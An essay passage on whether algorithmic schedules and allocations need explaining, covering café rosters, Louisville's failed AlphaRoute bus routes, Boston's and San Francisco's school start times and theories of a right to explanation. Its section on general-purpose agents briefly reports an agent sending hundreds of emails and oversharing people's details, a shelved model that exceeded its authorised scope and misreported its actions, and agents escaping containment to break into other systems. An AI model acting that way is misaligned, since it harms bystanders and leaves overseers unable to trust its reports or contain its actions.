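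Other tests have measured whether people like an explanation, which is easier than testing whether it helps them find errors. *Explaining Preference-driven Schedules* (Pozanco, Mosca and colleagues, 2022) describes software that assigned desks at the bank J.P. Morgan when Covid rules limited their number. If an employee could not have a desk on Thursday, the software listed the more important reasons other people had for needing one, such as meetings. Ten managers and assistants who had used the scheduling tool took about three minutes to write an explanation, while the software took less than a second.

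Pozanco and colleagues then showed 28 employees six explanations for each of two made-up cases and asked them to choose the three most satisfying. The software's explanations received 106 of the 168 choices. The most popular human explanation in each case was also the vaguest, with little more detail than that too many people had wanted the same day. But the employees saw only one person's preferences and schedule, so they could not check whether any of the reasons were true.

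The software also assumes that the schedule is optimal, so it is not designed to detect when it isn't. For teams of ten, it could produce an average of about 20 different explanations for the same refusal. That helps protect privacy, because a company can give a valid reason that doesn't reveal a colleague's confidential meeting. But the company can also choose the most persuasive reason, and an employee who sees only that one cannot tell what it leaves out.

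*Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025) describes a similar test with an imaginary meeting schedule. Participants compared a shorter and a longer explanation and said which was easier to understand and which they would give to other people. Their answers would not show whether they could spot a false explanation. Bleukx and colleagues were still preparing a study with the factory's planners when they published. A better test would plant known errors in schedules, including missing rules and wrong staff records, and count how many people found them with and without an explanation.

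### Rules short enough to remember

A scheduler can also avoid the problem by using a method that people can follow. Taub and Pianykh limited each of their decision rules to a few simple questions, citing research that suggests people can handle only about four variables at once. These short rules beat most random schedules. In their rule for mixing short and long jobs, the first question is whether the day is running late, and the second is whether more than half of the jobs are already on the schedule. The second question reduced costs by 8 per cent.

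When switching between kinds of job took extra time, the best rule was roughly to choose a long job after two short ones and a short job otherwise. Schedules from the full rule ranked, on average, at the 95th percentile of all possible schedules. A rule for days with breaks reached the 91st percentile but fell to the 82nd when Taub and Pianykh put more weight on avoiding idle time, so how well a short rule works can depend on the objective.

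Taub and Pianykh argue that a black box could improve on these results only slightly, but their figures do not establish this. They did not compare the rules with a solver, and a percentile does not measure how much worse a schedule is than the best one in money or time. They also did not test whether people could remember the rules or apply them correctly on a busy day.

In the café, taking turns in a fixed order produces Roster A. At the wages above, it costs $1,360, which is $80 (about 6 per cent) more than the solver's cheapest roster, but mistakes are easy to see. Everyone knows that Finn follows Eve, so if Ana's name appears after Eve's, any of the six can point out the mistake without software or a list of constraints.

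A rotation becomes harder to check as exceptions accumulate. One swap for a holiday is easy to follow, but with a dozen swaps, two trainees and a worker who can't do early shifts, the staff may no longer remember whose turn it is. A rule that everyone can check may also be the wrong rule. If a worker asked for more Sundays, the rotation would still assign them two, and staff who checked the schedule against the rule would find no mistake.

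## When does a good track record stop being enough?

People who cannot find a mistake in a schedule or its explanation often rely instead on the system's *track record*, its observed past results. A school that has used the same timetabling software for years without trouble has some reason to expect another good year. How strong that reason is depends on how many real tests the software has passed and whether next year will resemble previous years.

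### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a system fails on any given day with probability $p$, and one day's result has no bearing on the next. The chance of $n$ days without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To see which failure rates a clean record rules out with 95 per cent confidence, a statistician asks how high $p$ must be for such a record to have only a 5 per cent chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

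A 180-day school year without a failure rules out only failure rates above about 1.7 per cent, or three days a year. A bus system that fails one day a year on average has a 37 per cent chance of getting through a year without failing, so one such year hardly distinguishes it from a system that never fails. Showing that it fails less than one day in ten school years would take 5,400 days without a failure, or 30 school years.

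Even these figures are generous, because the days are not independent. A bus that can finish its route on Monday can probably finish the same route on Tuesday, but a new plan has no record on its first day. A year on one set of routes is therefore closer to one test of the software's ability to design routes than to 180, and one success rules out only failure rates above 95 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that the future will be like the past. Routing software that worked while a district had spare drivers may not work without them. A year of café rosters without problems includes only one Christmas Eve, so it is little evidence of how the software handles rare events. An update can change the solver or the forecast overnight, and the old record is then partly that of a different system. Staff can also change how they use the software. If baristas start marking themselves "unavailable"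 to avoid Saturdays, it applies the same rules to entries that no longer show only who can't work.

Some failures never enter the record. If a manager repairs the roster every Monday without reporting it, a year of rosters will seem to have worked. If people notice only half of all failures, a school year with no recorded failures rules out only failure rates above about 3.3 per cent. Durán's computational reliabilism does not rely on the track record alone.

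### Louisville's buses

On 9 August 2023, the first day of school, Jefferson County Public Schools in Louisville, Kentucky, began using bus routes designed with software from AlphaRoute. In *The tech company touting its MIT connection that stranded Kentucky school kids*, Loller, O'Brien and Schreiner (2023) report that buses failed to pick up some children in the morning and that others got home at nearly 10 p.m. The district cancelled six days of classes.

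The district had about 93,000 pupils and too few drivers. Its superintendent, Marty Pollio, said it could staff about 950 routes ten years earlier but only 550 in 2023 (Blad, 2023, *A District’s Bus ‘Disaster’ Highlights a Nationwide Driver Shortage*). The district had hired AlphaRoute, which grew out of work for Boston's schools, to find start times and routes that needed fewer drivers. That same August, the district also introduced a new plan for assigning pupils to schools, which its own staff expected to require at least 100 extra routes.

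The fullest account is an audit that the district commissioned, Prismatic Services' *An Assessment of the Transportation Program and the Transportation Activities*, published in March 2024. The auditors conducted 101 interviews, surveyed principals and examined the buses' GPS data. They found that AlphaRoute had asked the district to enter its planning rules in a spreadsheet, and that several answers were guesses. AlphaRoute then noted its own figures, most of them tighter:

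| Planning rule | District's answer | AlphaRoute's note |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each stop | "60?" seconds | 30 seconds |
| Extra time for each child | "10?" seconds | 5 seconds |
| Arrival before the morning bell | "15-20?" minutes | 5 minutes |
| Wait at a school before the next run | Probably 5 to 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Longest ride | Formerly 60 minutes, since extended | 70 minutes, or 90 for magnet schools |

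For a run with 12 stops and 48 children, the district's figures allow 20 minutes for stopping and boarding, while AlphaRoute's allow ten. Over three such runs, the difference takes half an hour out of the planned morning. The district's figures were guesses and may have been too high, but Prismatic concludes that the changes made it easier to plan with fewer buses and probably harder to drive the routes on time.

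The new start times also meant more runs per bus. Drivers had usually made two runs each morning and two each afternoon. Under the new plan most made three in the morning, and by January 2024 more than half of the buses had at least four in the afternoon. If each run has a 10 per cent chance of causing a delay, the chance of at least one delay is 19 per cent over two runs and 34 per cent over four, and a bus that finishes one run late starts the next one late.

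The GPS data from 9 August fit this pattern. At schools that started at 7:40, 45 per cent of recorded arrivals came after the bell, compared with 82 per cent at schools that started at 9:40. Across all schools the figure was 68 per cent. Some arrivals may have been wrongly recorded as late because the district had not set up the tracking software properly, but Prismatic considers it unlikely that all of the late arrivals were errors.

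### Who could have checked the routes

Nobody needed to understand AlphaRoute's solver to see that the plan was in trouble. Several groups could each have checked part of it, but most got the information late or never got it:

| Who | What they could judge | What they had before 9 August |
|---|---|---|
| School board | Whether the aims and trade-offs were acceptable | Presentations with few details of the trade-offs and no driver forecasts |
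| Leaders who dealt with AlphaRoute | Whether the plan followed the district's rules | Start times and charts of bus numbers in January, finished routes in July |
| Bus coordinators | Whether a driver could finish a route on time | Routes in mid-July, after one training session on the software |
| Principals | Whether buses would reach their school on time | Routes in July or, for most, August |
| Drivers | Whether a bus could follow the directions | Route sheets of more than 30 pages instead of about 12 |

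The charts that AlphaRoute sent in January came with a warning of longer walks and rides, but did not show how many children would have them. The transport director asked to join the planning, and the district refused. Some staff told the auditors that the department lacked experience or would not be objective. Its coordinators had access to the software in the spring, but the district told them to wait until the routes were finished. When they saw the routes, they found missing stops, late buses and runs that were too long. They worked 35 days in a row trying to fix these problems, often estimating driving times with Google Maps.

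District leaders knew about much of this before school started. Several days before 9 August, they had a report listing more than 70 schools where they expected buses to be 20 to 30 minutes late. One principal's team pointed out that some buses would not reach their school until more than an hour after dismissal. According to Prismatic, the central office essentially replied, "let's see what happens on the first day of school." It also put no extra staff on the phone line for parents.

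AlphaRoute also had a bad track record that Louisville could have found. Loller and colleagues report that Columbus, Ohio, began running AlphaRoute's routes in the fall of 2022, could not adjust them quickly with the company's software, and went back to its old software mid-year. Cincinnati was dissatisfied with the company's recommendations and had to redo its routes and inspect every stop. Louisville first hired AlphaRoute in 2021, before either problem arose, but its school board did not approve the new start times until March 2023. A call to either city before that vote would probably have been useful. Prismatic found no sign that anyone had checked the company's references.

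### What the company and the district dispute

AlphaRoute rejects much of the audit. Its chief executive, John Hanlon, told Louisville Public Media that the company delivered what it meant to be the final plan in May. He said the district then asked for another plan based on new pupil data, which it did not send until mid-June. An email supports part of this account. The district sent files on 13 June under the subject line "Data for Alpha Route Final Scenario". Prismatic dates the final delivery to 17 July, but other emails show that the plans were ready on 7 July and loaded into the company's software on 10 July. The auditors reply that the May files were incomplete and meant only for reviewing where stops would go.

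The two sides also disagree about roughly 5,000 stops that district staff added after the July delivery, which raised the total from 33,363 to 38,389. AlphaRoute and Pollio said staff had added stops without allowing enough time for them. Prismatic answers that many of the additions filled gaps in the company's plan, which had mostly left out two schools and about 1,500 pupils whom the district had allowed to stay at their old schools. Hanlon calls the claim about the two schools "100% untrue" and says fewer than 100 pupils lacked a morning or afternoon stop.

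The auditors' estimates of the necessary additions total 5,018 stops, almost exactly the number staff added. The match is less precise than it looks, because the figures are estimates and the categories may overlap. Neither the company nor the district could tell the auditors how many stops staff had added for each reason. Comparing AlphaRoute's original file with the list of eligible pupils would show who is right. Both explanations could also be partly true, since a necessary stop still takes time.

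Hanlon also argues that Prismatic had a conflict of interest, because it advises school districts on start times and routes. Prismatic replies that it sells neither algorithms nor routing software, and that it disclosed its routing work for a Maryland district when it bid for the contract. According to Louisville Public Media's *JCPS busing contractor disputes audit findings in report sent to school board*, AlphaRoute also complained that screenshots in the audit revealed how it had built its software. The district's operations chief, Rob Fulk, disputed the lead auditor's statement to the school board that the district was short of only 17 drivers, calling it "patently false".

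### How much was due to opacity

The solver's search probably explains very little of what went wrong. The main findings concern things people can read or count, such as the seconds allowed for a stop. If the plan did leave out two schools, people could have discovered this from a list of schools but not from a record of the search.

Not knowing the software's priorities mattered more. Before 2023, an estimated 50 to 70 per cent of runs used depots, where children change buses. Under AlphaRoute's plan fewer than 20 per cent did, and Prismatic found no record of why. The auditors also could not tell how much weight the software gave to later starts for teenagers, one of the district's stated aims. Twenty-two middle and high schools kept their 7:40 start, though the auditors found several that might have swapped times with nearby elementary schools. After comparing the number of buses each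 school needed, they concluded that one high school could have started later if two of three nearby elementary schools had started earlier. With an explanation of the software's priorities, the district could have asked about the depots and the start times before it adopted the plan.

Much of the remaining opacity was what Müller calls shallow, because someone in the organisation had the information and did not share it. In November 2022, staff expected about 550 drivers for the coming year, 100 fewer than the district wanted. The auditors found no sign that anyone told the board.

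Haste made all of this worse. The district normally finished its routes by early July and spent the rest of the month correcting them. But haste cannot fully explain the trouble, which continued after staff had had months to fix it. In a survey from December 2023 to January 2024, 66 per cent of principals said that transport was "much worse" than the year before. Buses drove 45 per cent more miles in December 2023 than in December 2022, which had the same number of school days. The driver shortage would have made any plan tight, and Pollio said that the new schedule left no room for error.

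Making three changes at once also meant the district could not easily go back, because its old routes fitted neither the new start times nor the new school assignments. It had planned a trial at a small number of schools in August 2022, but dropped it and changed everything a year later. No one can say how much each cause contributed to the failure. Better information about the rules and the expected delays could have given the board a reason to postpone the plan, but explaining the search could not have given the district more drivers.

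Aaron Schecter, a researcher at the University of Georgia who studies excessive trust in automation, suggested to Loller and colleagues that people had been "wooed by something that seemed sophisticated". He had not examined AlphaRoute's software. The audit gives a slightly different account. Most of the people who saw the routes, including principals and bus coordinators, distrusted them but had no power to stop the plan.

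Six days after the failure, the district ordered routing software from another company for $242,000. In early 2024 the auditors still found transport staff switching between home-made programs, Google Maps and Waze. Louisville Public Media's *Audit reveals JCPS botched transportation rollout* lists an in-house routing team among the improvements the district had made or promised. As part of the remedy, the district also decided to cut bus service to magnet schools, although Prismatic had warned that this would be inequitable, so some of the pupils who had suffered from the plan lost their buses.

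### Southwest Airlines in December 2022

Louisville's plan failed on its first day, but Southwest Airlines' crew scheduling had been through years of ordinary disruptions when a severe winter storm hit the United States just before Christmas 2022. The US Department of Transportation found that the airline cancelled 16,900 flights and stranded more than two million passengers. It imposed a $140 million penalty, mainly for how the airline treated those passengers. Southwest said last-minute cancellations came too fast for its software to match crews to flights, so staff had to reassign people by hand.

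The software had handled many smaller storms, but more of them would not have shown what happens when changes arrive faster than it can process them. The airline could clear each day's backlog until changes exceeded that limit, after which the backlog grew. A test with an artificially large number of cancellations would have revealed more than another year without a major disruption.

### A simple task for a general-purpose agent

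The software in Louisville and at Southwest could produce only routes or crew assignments, and a solver given the café's Sunday problem can return only a roster, so the worst it can do is return a bad one. A *general-purpose agent* is an AI system that takes instructions in ordinary language and carries them out with tools such as email and a web browser. If the café manager asked an agent for the roster, it could also promise Finn a day off or tell the whole staff why Eve is on medical leave, and the roster might still pass all 29 checks.

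Companies now offer such agents to the public. Meta launched Muse in September 2026, and it quickly rose to the top of an App Store list (Wright, 2026, *With Dots, OpenAI Wants You to Stop Being Afraid*). OpenAI introduced its own agents, called Dots, three weeks after Muse. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists their uses as including scheduling meetings, arranging travel and debugging computer systems. Each Dot has its own cloud computer (TechSpot, 2026, *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*).

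One early user, a co-founder of an AI startup, asked a Dot to organise an office move, which meant agreeing on a time with movers, arranging insurance and meeting the new building's requirements. InternetUA's *ШІ-агенту OpenAI доручили переїзд офісу, а він засипав усіх листами* (2026), which retells a Business Insider story, reports that the agent sent about 300 emails in a few days, sometimes three or four in a row to the same person. When somebody suggested meeting at 9:00, it wrote separately to ask whether that meant Pacific time. It also gave some of the people involved unnecessary details about others. The movers were still not confirmed, and the user found new ones without the agent.

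The user could easily check whether the office had movers. The emails were much harder to check, and he did not look at them for several days. He also couldn't easily have written down all the rules in advance, because few people would think to forbid four emails in a row. So the task was no longer low-complexity, even though booking movers is simple for a person who already knows how to write to strangers. Much of the inconvenience also fell on people who had not chosen the agent, such as the building manager, who had to start a new email thread because the old one had grown so long.

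The user is partly to blame, because he had repeatedly told the agent to handle things itself when it asked questions. The question about Pacific time was unnecessary, but Louisville might have benefited from a planner who asked what "60?" meant. An agent can also read a message saying that two baristas cannot yet run the coffee machine, whereas a solver with no field for that fact will ignore it. General-purpose agents may therefore notice omissions that narrower software cannot, but they may also make mistakes that it cannot.

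This is one person's story, and it doesn't give a failure rate. By the 3/n rule, someone would have to read 3,000 emails and find none harmful to show that fewer than one in a thousand does harm. That would take 25 hours at 30 seconds per email. According to OpenAI's documentation, an automatic review compares each email's recipient and content with the user's instructions and with safety rules before the agent sends it. The company still warns that Dots make mistakes and advises users to check the agents' work.

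A track record compiled this way might not apply after the next update. On 28 September 2026, the day before it introduced Dots, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a new model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the reason was safety. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the company had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. But *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than the previous model in two tests, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of how it reported what it had done. A user who judged it only by finished tasks could have seen an improvement. A model's track record is also less trustworthy when the model reports its actions less accurately.

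OpenAI caught the problem by testing before release, which it could not have done from a record of past use. Dots launched on the existing model, GPT-6 Astra. Wright notes that the launch followed months of reports about OpenAI agents escaping containment and breaking into other organisations' systems. Those incidents are little evidence of how often an agent mishandles a calendar, but they show how far its errors can extend beyond the task.

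The user who needed movers now has AI draft his emails and reads them before he sends them. This takes him some time, but he can again check for errors. A café manager could similarly have an agent read her staff's messages and draft rules for the roster, which she would then give to a solver. If the agent misread a message, the mistake would be in the draft rules, which she and her baristas could read before anyone's shifts changed.

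## When are people owed reasons even for an accurate allocation?

Louisville's bus plan failed because the buses ran late. Boston's plan did well on the school district's own aims, but the public rejected it. In 2017 the district, which was spending about a tenth of its budget on transport, held a contest for better bus routes and school hours. An MIT team made up of professor Dimitris Bertsimas and doctoral students Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin won both parts.

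The district used the team's routes. Route Fifty, a news site for state and local government, reported that ten employees had previously spent thousands of hours drawing routes by hand. The software drew a full set in 30 minutes. The district cut 50 buses, about 8 per cent of the fleet, without making rides or walks to the stop longer. *Optimizing schools' start time and bus routes* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) puts the savings at $5 million a year.

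The school hours were harder to change. One bus can serve several schools in a morning only if they start at different times, so start times largely determine how many buses a district needs. Teenagers sleep less when school starts early, and the team's plan would have cut the share of high school pupils with an early start from 74 to 6 per cent by changing the hours of about 85 per cent of schools. The school committee voted unanimously for new start times on 6 December 2017, and families learned their own school's hours the next day. The district dropped the plan within weeks.

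### Why Boston's families objected

One explanation is that people did not understand the plan. Joichi Ito, then at MIT, thought people would have judged the new hours better on the whole if they had known that the software was optimising for goals such as teenagers' sleep and getting young children home before dark. Ellen Goodman, a law professor, quotes this view in The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process*.

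The bus routes are evidence against blaming the solver's opacity. The same team made them with similar methods, and no parent could have followed that search either, yet the district adopted them. But the routes did not change most families' days, so the comparison cannot show how people would have reacted to a large change that they fully understood.

Some of the objections did not depend on a misunderstanding. A family whose child's school start moved from 9:30 to 7:15 already knew the fact that mattered most to them. The NAACP and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights also opposed the plan, even though it would have given about 54 per cent of pupils in each major racial group the start between 8 and 9 a.m. that most parents wanted. They objected because poorer households are less able to rearrange their days. The district had compared start times across groups, which does not measure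 how hard a change is for the people who have to make it.

Another explanation is that the district consulted families poorly, even though it held 17 meetings and reached about 10,000 people. Goodman reports that the consultation did not properly describe how pupils' days would change, and critics quoted by the Boston Teachers Union complained that nobody had asked parents whether they would accept earlier starts for elementary schools. Families had discussed the plan's aims without seeing what those aims would mean for them.

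Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026), in *Let's Have a Conversation*, also say that Boston's plan failed because people felt excluded. Martin helped design that plan, so he is partly judging his own work. Their experiment suggests why asking people once, in advance, may not work. They had language models play principals, parents and officials choosing start times for ten schools, with three possible times each, or $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ schedules. Each simulated person had a hidden score for every schedule. The scheduling software found a simulated person's favourite schedule 17 per cent of the time when that person tried to say everything relevant in a single message, and 65 per cent of the time when the two could go back and forth over concrete proposals. The experiment didn't test real parents, but they probably find it no easier to list everything they care about before they have seen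 a timetable.

The simplest explanation is that some families lost. Bertsimas took roughly this view, saying that it is hard to see the big picture when your own children are worse off. Sharing buses requires some schools to start early, so moving high schools out of the early slot moves other schools into it. Consultation cannot change that, but it can change which families lose and how much. Goodman thinks a plan that gave more weight to keeping existing hours might have won more support, though with some loss of equity.

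The losses probably explain most of the anger, and the consultation probably explains why it came as such a surprise. Opacity about the plan's priorities may have made both worse, but opacity about the search seems to have mattered very little.

### What San Francisco did differently

Delarue and Martin got a second chance in December 2020, when San Francisco's school district asked Delarue for help. California had passed a law requiring high schools to start no earlier than 8:30 and middle schools no earlier than 8:00, and the city's schools had as many as 18 start times. According to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now teaches, the team looked for thousands of good-enough plans, meaning ones that would not badly overrun the bus budget, rather than the single best plan. A simpler estimate of bus costs let the software produce a schedule in tens of seconds, compared with 30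 minutes in Boston. Officials could tick conditions in a spreadsheet and see the best options that remained.

By April 2021 the district had chosen a plan in which schools started at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30. The plan saved nearly $5.5 million a year in transport. Delarue, Lian and Martin (2025) report in *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* that all 133 schools changed their hours that year.

It is unclear how much families took part in the choice. Drossman and colleagues say that parents and principals could also explore the options, while the other accounts describe a tool for policymakers. San Francisco also had advantages that Boston lacked. By law, the district could not keep its old hours, and the pandemic had already disrupted morning routines because schools were teaching online. With only one district and no comparison, nobody can say how much the spreadsheet contributed to the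 success.

A survey the following year suggests that the process did not make people like a result that was bad for them. INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) reports that most of the nearly 28,000 elementary school parents and staff who answered approved of the changes. A student's poster, Georgia Tech's *Surprise?* (2023), analyses 6,304 responses and gives an average satisfaction of 3.26 out of 5. The average was 4.09 among parents who got their first choice of hours, 2.73 among those who got their second, and 1.84 among those who got their third. If everyone who gave a rating belonged to one of these groups, between 39 and 63 per cent of them got their first choice. In a district where that share was lower, respondents might have been much angrier, whatever tools officials had used.

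### Planning, objecting and being governed

Several philosophers argue that people who lose out are owed reasons even if the result is good and they will be unhappy with or without an explanation.

Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, bases her argument on *informed self-advocacy*, a person's ability to present her interests to those who make decisions about her and to adjust her behavior to their rules. Vredenburgh argues that this ability matters especially in hierarchical institutions that people have not freely chosen, that opacity seriously threatens it, and that explanations protect it without imposing too great a burden. The explanations she defends cover how rules led to a decision and what justifies those rules.

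Suppose a Boston parent learns that her son's school will start at 7:15 because its buses go on to serve a nearby high school. She can ask whether the buses could serve a different high school. If she learns that the early start will last only until the district replaces some buses, she can pay for a year of after-school care instead of moving him to another school. If the district tells her only that the plan scored well on its aims, she can't do either, even if that is true.

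The argument is weaker for a café because a barista can look for another job, while a pupil has to go to school. But if the barista can't afford a month without pay, or every café nearby uses the same software, she is not much freer to leave than the pupil.

Lazar (2022) makes a different argument, about power, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*. Lazar argues that when an institution governs people and the stakes are high, it must follow proper procedures and have the right to decide, in addition to deciding well. The community that gave the institution that right can withdraw it only if people can tell how the institution is using it. Lazar concludes that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to work out whether the institution is governing them legitimately, and that they need explanations to do so.

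Lazar illustrates the point with a town that decides to appoint 100 special constables to deal with litter. A computer picks them at random, tells each of them privately and keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up some litter that you didn't drop. She is a constable, but no one else can find that out. Lazar thinks the town has failed to give her authority over you, although the selection was fair and worked as intended.

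On this view an institution owes explanations mainly to the whole community and only partly to the person affected, which makes the duty easier to meet. If asked about any decision, the institution must be able to say which rules it applied, what evidence it used, whether it treated like cases alike and who was responsible. It need not explain every decision or the technical workings of a model. Lazar adds that people should know if several models performed about equally well and an engineer chose between them arbitrarily. The same applies when two schedules tie for the best score.

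Lazar also allows that the requirements can be lax when little is at stake. When a system matters little to each person but a great deal overall, Lazar holds that people mostly need an explanation of its overall effects. A district's school hours are an example for many families, though not for those facing a two-hour change.

One objection is London's argument that patients would rather have a treatment that works than one that doctors can explain. Lazar answers that people would have good reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator. He adds that opacity is easier to accept in medicine because trials can verify the results, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same thing.

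Boston's plans for bus routes and school hours fit this distinction fairly well. Anyone could count the buses and time the rides, and families and the district both wanted a cheaper service that was no slower. For school hours, the district could measure its savings, but there was no agreed measure of a good schedule, and what suited the district or the high schools was bad for many families with younger children. If Lazar is right, Boston could leave its bus routes largely unexplained but owed the public an explanation of how it had traded some families' interests against others' in setting school hours.

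### Grounds for a challenge

People may also need reasons so that they can get a mistake corrected. A system that is right 95 per cent of the time is accurate by most standards, but people in the other 5 per cent need a way to show that the decision about them was wrong. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, call this *contestability* and define it as giving people information they can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. They distinguish it from justification, which concerns whether an institution should use the system at all, and from *recourse*, which is advice on how to get a better result next time.

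Huang and Grote ask whether *counterfactual explanations* can serve this purpose. These tell a person what would have changed the result, for example that the bank would have approved her loan if she had earned $5,000 more. They are easy to produce and understand, but one is rarely enough to support a challenge, because many can be true at once. A rejected job applicant might have got an interview if he had had another year's experience, and also if he had been white. The company can truthfully tell him about the experience without mentioning his race.

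Checking whether a decision rested on any improper ground takes many counterfactuals. A model might reject a woman who isn't white and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man with the same record. Two such characteristics require three tests, three characteristics require seven, and ten require 1,023, even if each characteristic has only one alternative value.

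Counterfactuals are also a poor way to find clerical errors. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a bank turns down Aisha's mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. A counterfactual about her savings would not reveal the mistake. The bank could more simply show her the record and ask whether it is right. Similarly, a barista whom the software wrongly lists as free on Sundays needs to see her own entry more than she needs an explanation of the roster.

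For other cases, Huang and Grote suggest letting people put several questions of their own to the system, with help from a case worker who knows what to ask. Ana, for example, could ask what happens when the solver runs again with her two-Sunday limit added. They acknowledge that the drawbacks include the case worker's time and the risk that repeated questions reveal private data or teach people to game the system. Allocations raise a further difficulty that loans do not, because a family that wins its challenge over a school place may take that place from another family, so the family holding it has an interest in the reasons too.

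### Could a check or an appeal do instead?

Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue in *No right to an explanation* (2025) that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, people have no right to one. According to a summary from MINT, a research group with which both are affiliated, they consider a general right often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. One can agree with much of this and still think that a particular district owes a particular family an explanation.

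A more practical reply is that other safeguards would protect people just as well. Huang and Grote mention a proposal to have independent institutions establish that such systems are safe, as they do for medicines. Patients take approved drugs without understanding them, and families could accept school hours set by an approved system in the same way. Independent testing has the advantage of protecting people who never ask for an explanation. But Huang and Grote object that it leaves individuals with nothing to do for themselves. It also doesn't help a parent plan her year, and a test of the whole system could easily miss one wrong address.

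An appeal is closer to what people need. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, agrees that accurate systems can lack legitimacy, meaning that the people subject to them do not accept their authority as rightful. Where explaining each decision is not feasible, Abiri proposes published principles, short letters giving reasons for decisions with serious consequences, and a predictable way to have a decision reviewed. Boston had no such review procedure for unhappy families. Goodman points out that the contest did not require one, so the winners had no reason to build it.

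Appeals work much better when people know what a decision was based on. Suppose a district assigns 1,000 school places and gets 20 wrong because of mistyped addresses. Its staff have time to review 50 appeals. If families have no idea which assignments are wrong, 50 appeals chosen at random will include, on average, one of the 20 errors. If the district sends every family the address it used and the rule it applied, most of the 20 affected families can spot the mistake.

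Institutions sometimes have good reason to keep a rule secret, since people can exploit a rule they know in detail. In those cases, Lazar would have the institution explain itself to the public's representatives instead. That may satisfy the community's claim to know how it is governed, but it does not help a parent who needs to plan or object.

### What a lottery gets right

A lottery seems to be a counterexample to all of this. Suppose 100 families apply for 40 places at a school, and the school draws names from a drum. There is no reason why one child got a place and another did not, yet many people would call the result fair.

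The losing families still knew the rule before the draw and could plan around a 40 per cent chance. They can object to the rule, for example because it ignores a child whose sister already attends. If the school draws the names in public, they can also see that it followed the rule. Lazar's constables were also chosen at random, but the trouble was that nobody could verify the choice. A lottery can be fair without an explanation of the outcome because the rule is fully explained and people can check that it was followed.

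It also matters that the applicants' claims are equal. If one child uses a wheelchair and the school is the only accessible one in the district, a draw that ignores the child's need wrongly treats unequal claims as equal, even if the rule was announced in advance.

Software that breaks ties can look like a lottery even when it follows a fixed rule. Suppose two baristas are equally suitable for the late shift every week, and the solver always picks whichever name comes first in the staff file. That choice is as arbitrary as a coin toss, but over a year a coin would give each of them about 26 late shifts, while the solver gives one of them all 52. If the manager had announced beforehand that ties go by file order, the staff would have objected at once. A random draw among the tied rosters would be fairer and no harder to run, provided the staff could check it.

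### When the rule is enough

Outside lotteries, an explanation of the rule is enough if a person can use it to check her own result. A teacher whose posting depends on points cannot do that from her own file alone. If the ministry also publishes the lowest score that won a post at each school, the rule becomes nearly as useful to her as a personal explanation. If she has 62 points and applied to a school where the last post went to someone with 58, she knows that something needs explaining, without learning anyone's name.

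A single number is not enough to explain a roster or a set of school hours. People also need to know something about the outcome, such as which other schools share their buses.

Even a complete, published rule can have effects that nobody sees by reading it. Since 2018 the United Kingdom has used a formula, the Transplant Benefit Score, to allocate many donated livers. It estimates how long a patient would live over the next five years with the liver on offer, and subtracts how long she would live over the same period without it. Doctors could look up the formula, but complaints about its effect on younger patients became widely known only around 2023.

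The five-year limit is one source of the problem. Suppose a 30-year-old would live 3.2 of the next five years without a transplant and 4.8 with one, for a score of 1.6. A 62-year-old would live 2.5 without and 4.4 with, for a score of 1.9. The older patient comes first, even if the younger one could expect another thirty years after those five and the older one only ten. Five years may be a defensible limit, since longer forecasts are less certain. But to see whom it disadvantages, someone has to run the formula on many patients or look at who has been waiting, and a patient given only her own score could do neither. The public needed both the published rule and its results by age.

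### Does an explanation make a division seem fairer?

The arguments so far are about what people are owed. Lee and colleagues tested a separate question, whether explanations make an allocation *feel* fair, with 71 people in 23 groups. Each group used software to divide snacks and drinks worth $1 to $5 apiece, and kept what they were given. Participants spread points across the items to show how much they wanted each one. They then rated the fairness of the result after seeing it, after an explanation, and after a chance to change it.

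The explanation first showed the rule in simple diagrams. Participants said in interviews that this alone did not make them trust the software or see the result as fair. The explanation then showed a table of what everyone had asked for and received, which made the result seem fairer to some people and less fair to others. Some stopped feeling sorry for a member of the group when they saw that he wanted the items they disliked. Others had been content until they saw that they had done much better or worse than the rest.

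The software maximised the product of everyone's points, a rule that allows such gaps. Suppose one division would give two people 55 points each and another would give them 90 and 35, with no change for anyone else. The products are 3,025 and 3,150, so the software would choose the unequal division. One participant accepted the rule until he saw a result like this and realised that he cared more about equality. Something similar may have happened to Boston's families, who approved of later high school starts before they saw the new hours.

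Control over the result had a more consistent effect. Participants could try out other divisions, first alone and then as a group, and afterwards all the groups considered the software's division fair. Only five groups (22 per cent) changed it. Some people said they had tried to improve on the division and couldn't. Others valued hearing why someone wanted an item, such as a snack for a flight.

The experiment can't separate these influences. Every group had the explanation first and the control last, and control came with a conversation, which may explain much of its effect. The groups were also small, and they were dividing snacks. The nearest equivalent in a café would be letting staff see the draft roster and trade shifts before it becomes final, which is easy with ten people but would be hard to do across a school district.

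The interviews also show a risk in relying on how fair people feel a result to be, because an explanation can make people accept a result they had good reason to change. After seeing how their points led to the result, twelve participants stopped holding the software responsible and blamed themselves or each other for entering the wrong numbers. Eleven found it hard to go against the scores. In one group, a participant wanted to give an item to someone who valued it more, and the two had agreed, but the group left the division alone after a third person pointed out how far the giver's total would fall.

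## Which schedules and allocations does the law require to be explained?

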